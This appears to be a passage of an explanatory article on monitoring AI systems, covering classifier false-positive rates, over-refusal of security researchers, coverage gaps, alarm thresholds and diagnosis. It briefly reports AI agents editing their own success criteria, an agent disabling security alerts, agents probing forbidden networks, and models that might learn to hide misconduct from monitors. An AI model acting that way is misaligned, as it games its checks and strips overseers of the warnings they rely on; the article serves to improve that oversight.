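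OpenAI has not published detection rates, precision or false positive rates for the system. It reports that monitors built on its model GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than monitors built on two related models, Terra and Luna. Part of that advantage came from instructions the company had optimised for Sol.

METR and Redwood Research tested an earlier version of the system for three weeks in July and August and found several gaps in coverage. One gap may have kept the system from reviewing about 10% of the Codex traffic it was supposed to monitor between May and July. If harmful sessions were spread evenly across that traffic, this would have limited recall to about 90%, however good the classifiers were. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses and is still working on one.

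OpenAI also uses AI agents as auditors. *How we measure alignment* explains that these agents change tasks and environments, watch how a model responds, and adapt their next attempt to draw out misbehaviour. Developers can then check whether their safeguards would detect that misbehaviour. This tests the safeguards on situations that don't appear in any recorded incident, though only those the auditors find.

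### How often do real classifiers flag harmless work?

In early 2025, Anthropic tested its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations and block help with dangerous weapons, on 5,000 ordinary conversations. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, an increase that could have been due to chance. A version from early 2026 refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Nearly all such traffic is harmless, so these figures are close to false positive rates. At these rates, ten million sessions would produce about 38,000 wrong refusals with the older version and 5,000 with the newer one.

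Companies publish overall flag rates more readily than false positive rates, and the two are easy to confuse. In *Models watching models*, Olickel (2026) ran a fast classifier called Jev on 220,297 tool calls by AI agents, and it flagged 3,814 (1.73%) as dangerous. Some flags were justified, for instance when an agent had edited the criteria for its own success. The false positive rate therefore can't be much above 1.73% and may be well below it, but measuring it requires checking the flagged calls.

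At a rate of 1.73% per call, an agent that made 100 calls would have an 83% chance of being flagged at least once if flags occurred at random. Olickel considers Jev useful for sorting tool calls but would not trust it to keep agents secure.

The rate of false alarms can be much higher for some users than the average. Suppose biologists who study infectious diseases and people who defend computer networks account for 50,000 of the ten million sessions and half of the 5,000 wrong refusals. The system would wrongly refuse 5% of their sessions, a hundred times the average. A researcher with 20 sessions a week would lose about one a week, while most other users would never notice the classifier.

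The commercial models' refusal to analyse the log of the July break-in was the same kind of mistake. Hugging Face explains that the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The company switched to a model on its own machines, which also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials in the log private. It now advises other defenders to choose and check such a model before they need it.

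The company did not conclude that hosted models should have no safeguards, and it passed its experience on to the providers. The classifiers had correctly recognised attack commands, but the commands alone did not show who was sending them or why. A provider could reduce such refusals by verifying security teams and laboratories in advance and setting a higher threshold for refusal on their accounts. It would then have to watch those accounts for theft, because they would be more valuable to criminals than ordinary ones.

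### Alarms that people dismiss, and incidents without an alarm

A human reviewer makes the final check on each alarm and can dismiss true ones. If 999 of every 1,000 alarms are harmless, the reviewer soon expects the next one to be harmless too. If that expectation leads the reviewer to dismiss half of the true alarms, a classifier with 99% recall gives a system with about 50% recall, and the classifier's own test results will not show this drop. Sidhu and colleagues warn that as AI systems and their monitors grow, it may become harder to balance sensitivity against the burden of checking alarms.

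An alarm can seem routine because it has a plausible explanation. When a hacking alert goes off during a security test, for example, the test is usually the cause. But if it is, the activity should stay within the systems the test is allowed to touch. Responders can check this before closing the alert, which takes a few more minutes and would catch the exceptions.

Some incidents never trigger an alarm. Yan and colleagues (2025) found that people had to report 38.3% of cloud incidents, which Sidhu and colleagues see as evidence of systematic gaps in automatic coverage. They add that incidents with widely scattered effects may be invisible to the company running the system, so they can be found only through the people affected.

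Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, found a somewhat smaller gap in their own service at Microsoft, where monitors detected about 74% of 156 serious incidents between April and June 2025. Most of the incidents were technical failures, and about 74% of all 156 produced the same standard server error, which software can easily count. An agent that grants a refund it should have refused produces no error code, so people may have to report a larger share of behaviour changes than of breakdowns.

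One category in the Microsoft study, operational failures, includes monitoring problems such as misconfigured alerts, missing telemetry, and late detection on services with little traffic. On such a service, every request may fail without reaching a threshold of 100 errors an hour. Ranganathan and colleagues recommend thresholds that adapt to each service's normal level.

Alerts can also stop for reasons unrelated to safety. An OpenAI agent once disabled security alerts because it interpreted a user's instruction not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, as covering the alerts too. A period without alarms is reassuring only if the operator knows the alarms still work. The operator can test this by regularly sending a harmless fake incident through the system and checking that somebody responds.

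Neither study counts incidents that both monitors and people missed. If there were any, the true share that monitors detect must be lower. Records of near misses could help. Sidhu and colleagues point out that established high-risk industries collect these systematically, whereas AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. An agent that probes a forbidden network and fails would be a near miss. If responders record the attempt as a false alarm because no harm resulted, the company loses an early warning.

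### Choosing a threshold

Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator decides how high it must be to trigger an alarm. Raising the threshold removes false alarms but also loses some true ones. In Olickel's data, raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 would cut the number of flagged calls by 72%, from 3,814 to 1,055. In Olickel's plot of calls that reviewers considered hazardous, nine scored between 0.52 and 0.82, and a threshold of 0.6 would miss five of them.

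Whether that is a good trade depends on what each error costs. Suppose a response costs *C*_F when the session is harmless and saves *C*_M when the session is harmful. It is worthwhile when the probability *p* that the session is harmful satisfies

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

Holding a suspicious refund for a day might cost the online shop £1 in annoyance if the customer is honest and save it £39 if the customer is a fraudster. The shop should then hold any refund with more than a 2.5% chance of being fraudulent. Closing the account might cost £160 in lost business if the customer is honest and save £40 if the customer is a fraudster, so the shop should close it only if the chance of fraud exceeds 80%. An operator with several possible responses therefore needs several thresholds, because a classifier score high enough to justify a delay may be too low to justify a closure.

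The base rate enters through *p*. If one session in a million is harmful, and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, an alarm justifies a response only if it is about a million times as likely for a harmful session as for a harmless one. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, this likelihood ratio only needs to be about 1,000. The fast classifier in the example has a ratio of 0.99 / 0.001, or 990, so its alarm alone is not quite enough to justify a response.

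Such calculations are less helpful when a miss could be catastrophic, because nobody can reliably estimate the harm. An operator can instead work out how many alarms its staff can investigate properly and set the threshold so that only about that many cases, those with the highest scores, raise an alarm. If a team can check 50 alarms a day and already gets 500, lowering the threshold further will not lead to more investigations.

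Penalising flagged reasoning during training could also reduce the number of alarms, but the model might only learn to hide its misconduct. OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a training example triggers its monitors, and keeps the example in the training data.

### When the alarm is right and the diagnosis is wrong

Suppose the service's alarms have a precision of 91%, and its investigators identify the correct cause of 80% of true alarms. About 73% of all alarms then lead to the right response, 9% are false, and 18% are true alarms attributed to the wrong cause. The service now has more to gain from better diagnosis than from fewer false alarms.

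A wrong diagnosis can also make a true alarm look false. Suppose the shop's misuse monitor flags 160 refunds that the agent granted because the order database was sending wrong delivery dates. A fraud specialist checks the accounts, finds that the customers are honest and closes all 160 cases as false alarms. The specialist is right that there was no misuse, but the database will keep sending wrong dates. If the shop then raises the monitor's threshold to stop these alarms, it will lose its only warning of the fault. The specialist should record the cases as "not misuse, cause unknown" and pass them to whoever maintains the database.

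The harm can also fall on a victim. If a thief uses a stolen API key to attack other companies, an alarm about the account is correct. But if the provider blames the customer and closes the account, it will interrupt the customer's business, and the customer may lose the usage records needed to find out how the thief got the key. Revoking the key would stop the attack just as quickly and leave the account open while the provider investigates.
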